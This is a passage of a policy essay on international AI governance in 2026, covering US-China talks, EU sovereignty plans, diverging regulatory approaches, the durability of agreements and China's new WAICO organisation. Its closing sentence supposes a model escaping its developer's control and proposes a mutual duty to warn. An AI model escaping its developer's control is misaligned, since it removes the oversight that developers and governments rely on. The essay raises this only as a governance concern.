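Washington has been more willing to make limited agreements with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks, with a first meeting due by November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary said Trump and President Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement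 commits the US to regulating its developers, but they suggest that the administration will discuss restraint when it fears what a rival might do.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, is pursuing a broader agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. She argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to recur. Members of the European Parliament broadly supported co-operation with both the United States and China but disagreed about how much to regulate, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, told them that the EU wants joint work on evaluation, verification and security, which would not require identical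 laws.

Virkkunen also believes the two systems are already converging. She told Axios that Europe regulates in advance, while in the United States protections often come through court cases. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, compares two recent examples. On 1 September the Commission sent questionnaires to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright, and in August Meta settled with 51 American attorneys general over teenagers' use of its social networks.

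The comparison works better for familiar harms than for catastrophic ones. A court can order a company to change a product that has hurt people, but a lawsuit after a biological attack would come too late. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are better evidence for Virkkunen's view, because they also apply before harm occurs.

Advocates of technological sovereignty want Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers, whatever rules the partners agree. The American order of 12 June strengthened their case, because Anthropic complied by suspending Mythos and Fable for all its customers, including Americans (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Virkkunen evidently considers sovereignty compatible with co-operation. She cited the episode as a reason for technological sovereignty and also called for co-operation on powerful models,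 according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The Commission had already proposed a sovereignty package on 3 June. It would sort cloud and AI providers into four levels and let American companies compete only in the lower two. Full independence is a long way off, since Europe has only about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even a modest European alternative, though, would make it easier for the EU to enforce its own rules when the US government objects.

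Two think tanks use the phrase "managed interdependence" for almost opposite things. Calcara and Meyers, writing for the Brussels-based CERRE, use it to warn of a relationship in which the United States has more leverage and the two sides settle each dispute separately. GMF's article on a transatlantic partnership uses it for the goal of having governments decide together which technologies need sovereign control, which they can safely buy from trusted partners and which they could easily replace.

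The disagreement is partly about whether the United States would accept limits on its leverage. GMF argues that American companies can challenge their government in court and have little incentive to comply with extreme demands, such as cutting off cloud services. Anthropic's compliance in June weakens that argument, although a national security order is harder for a company to resist than an ordinary request. Besides joint risk assessments, Calcara and Meyers suggest regular talks and co-operation on older types of chips, where European and American interests are closer. They leave a "club" of like-minded democracies for the long run.

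### Can coordination survive unpredictable US policy?

Calcara and Meyers put unpredictable American policy first among the barriers to co-operation. In September 2025 Washington proposed extending its export controls to companies majority-owned by a firm already subject to them. It suspended the change after Trump and Xi met the following month. European governments worry that another deal with China could alter controls they have adopted at some cost to their own companies. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

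In the laxity game, governments have reason to keep a promise only if the arrangement is likely enough to last. Suppose two governments play the game every year, and each will stay lax forever once the other has been lax. If the arrangement has a 50% chance of surviving each year, it lasts two years on average. A government that keeps its promise can then expect 3 + 3 = 6 points, and one that breaks it immediately can expect 4 + 2 = 6. If the chance of survival is any lower, a government can expect more points by breaking its promise. Agreements on exports and model security are therefore fragile unless both sides expect them to outlast the current government, or unless penalties take effect quickly.

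Agreements on a common format are sturdier because neither side gains by leaving. For example, the AI Office and California could adopt a common incident form without a federal signature, and it would remain just as useful to them if policy in Washington changed. The federal government could still interfere by classifying the information or forbidding developers to share it.

Trade retaliation is harder to avoid. After the Commission fined Google in July under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump threatened tariffs unless the Commission reversed the penalties. A large fine on an American AI developer could provoke the same response. Identical laws would not solve this, because the Commission would still have to punish American companies that broke them.

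The midterm elections in November may help a little. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and some Republicans share their interest in AI safety rules. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees this as an opening to discuss global governance with Congress. But Trump keeps his veto and most powers over trade and foreign policy. European officials could use the next two years to prepare formats and test methods with US states, so they have something that works to offer if federal policy changes.

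### What China's new organisation changes

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. WAICO is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no thresholds, tests or audits, so WAICO doesn't yet offer a rival set of rules for frontier models.

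WAICO's main appeal may be representation. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most countries have no frontier developers and little say in the EU's or California's rules. If Western governments agreed on a common rulebook among themselves and then asked everyone else to adopt it, they would strengthen WAICO's case to potential members.

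WAICO could also split the world into two camps with incompatible formats. Indonesia's government, for example, might then receive one kind of safety report from Chinese developers and another from American ones. A summary that lets it compare the two would help, and Western regulators could offer one without asking Indonesia to leave WAICO. US pressure on countries to choose between the American and Chinese coalitions undermines this approach.

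A floor for the most serious risks would have a large gap without China, whose companies build the strongest models outside the United States. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and common standards, but neither the US nor China signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Xi did call for co-operation on safety in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). WAICO may eventually provide a place to discuss a floor, but an agreement that binds the leading developers would need both governments, and they are more likely to reach one in their bilateral talks. They could begin with a duty to warn each other when a model escapes its developer's control, because accepting that duty would not require either government to weaken its own developers.
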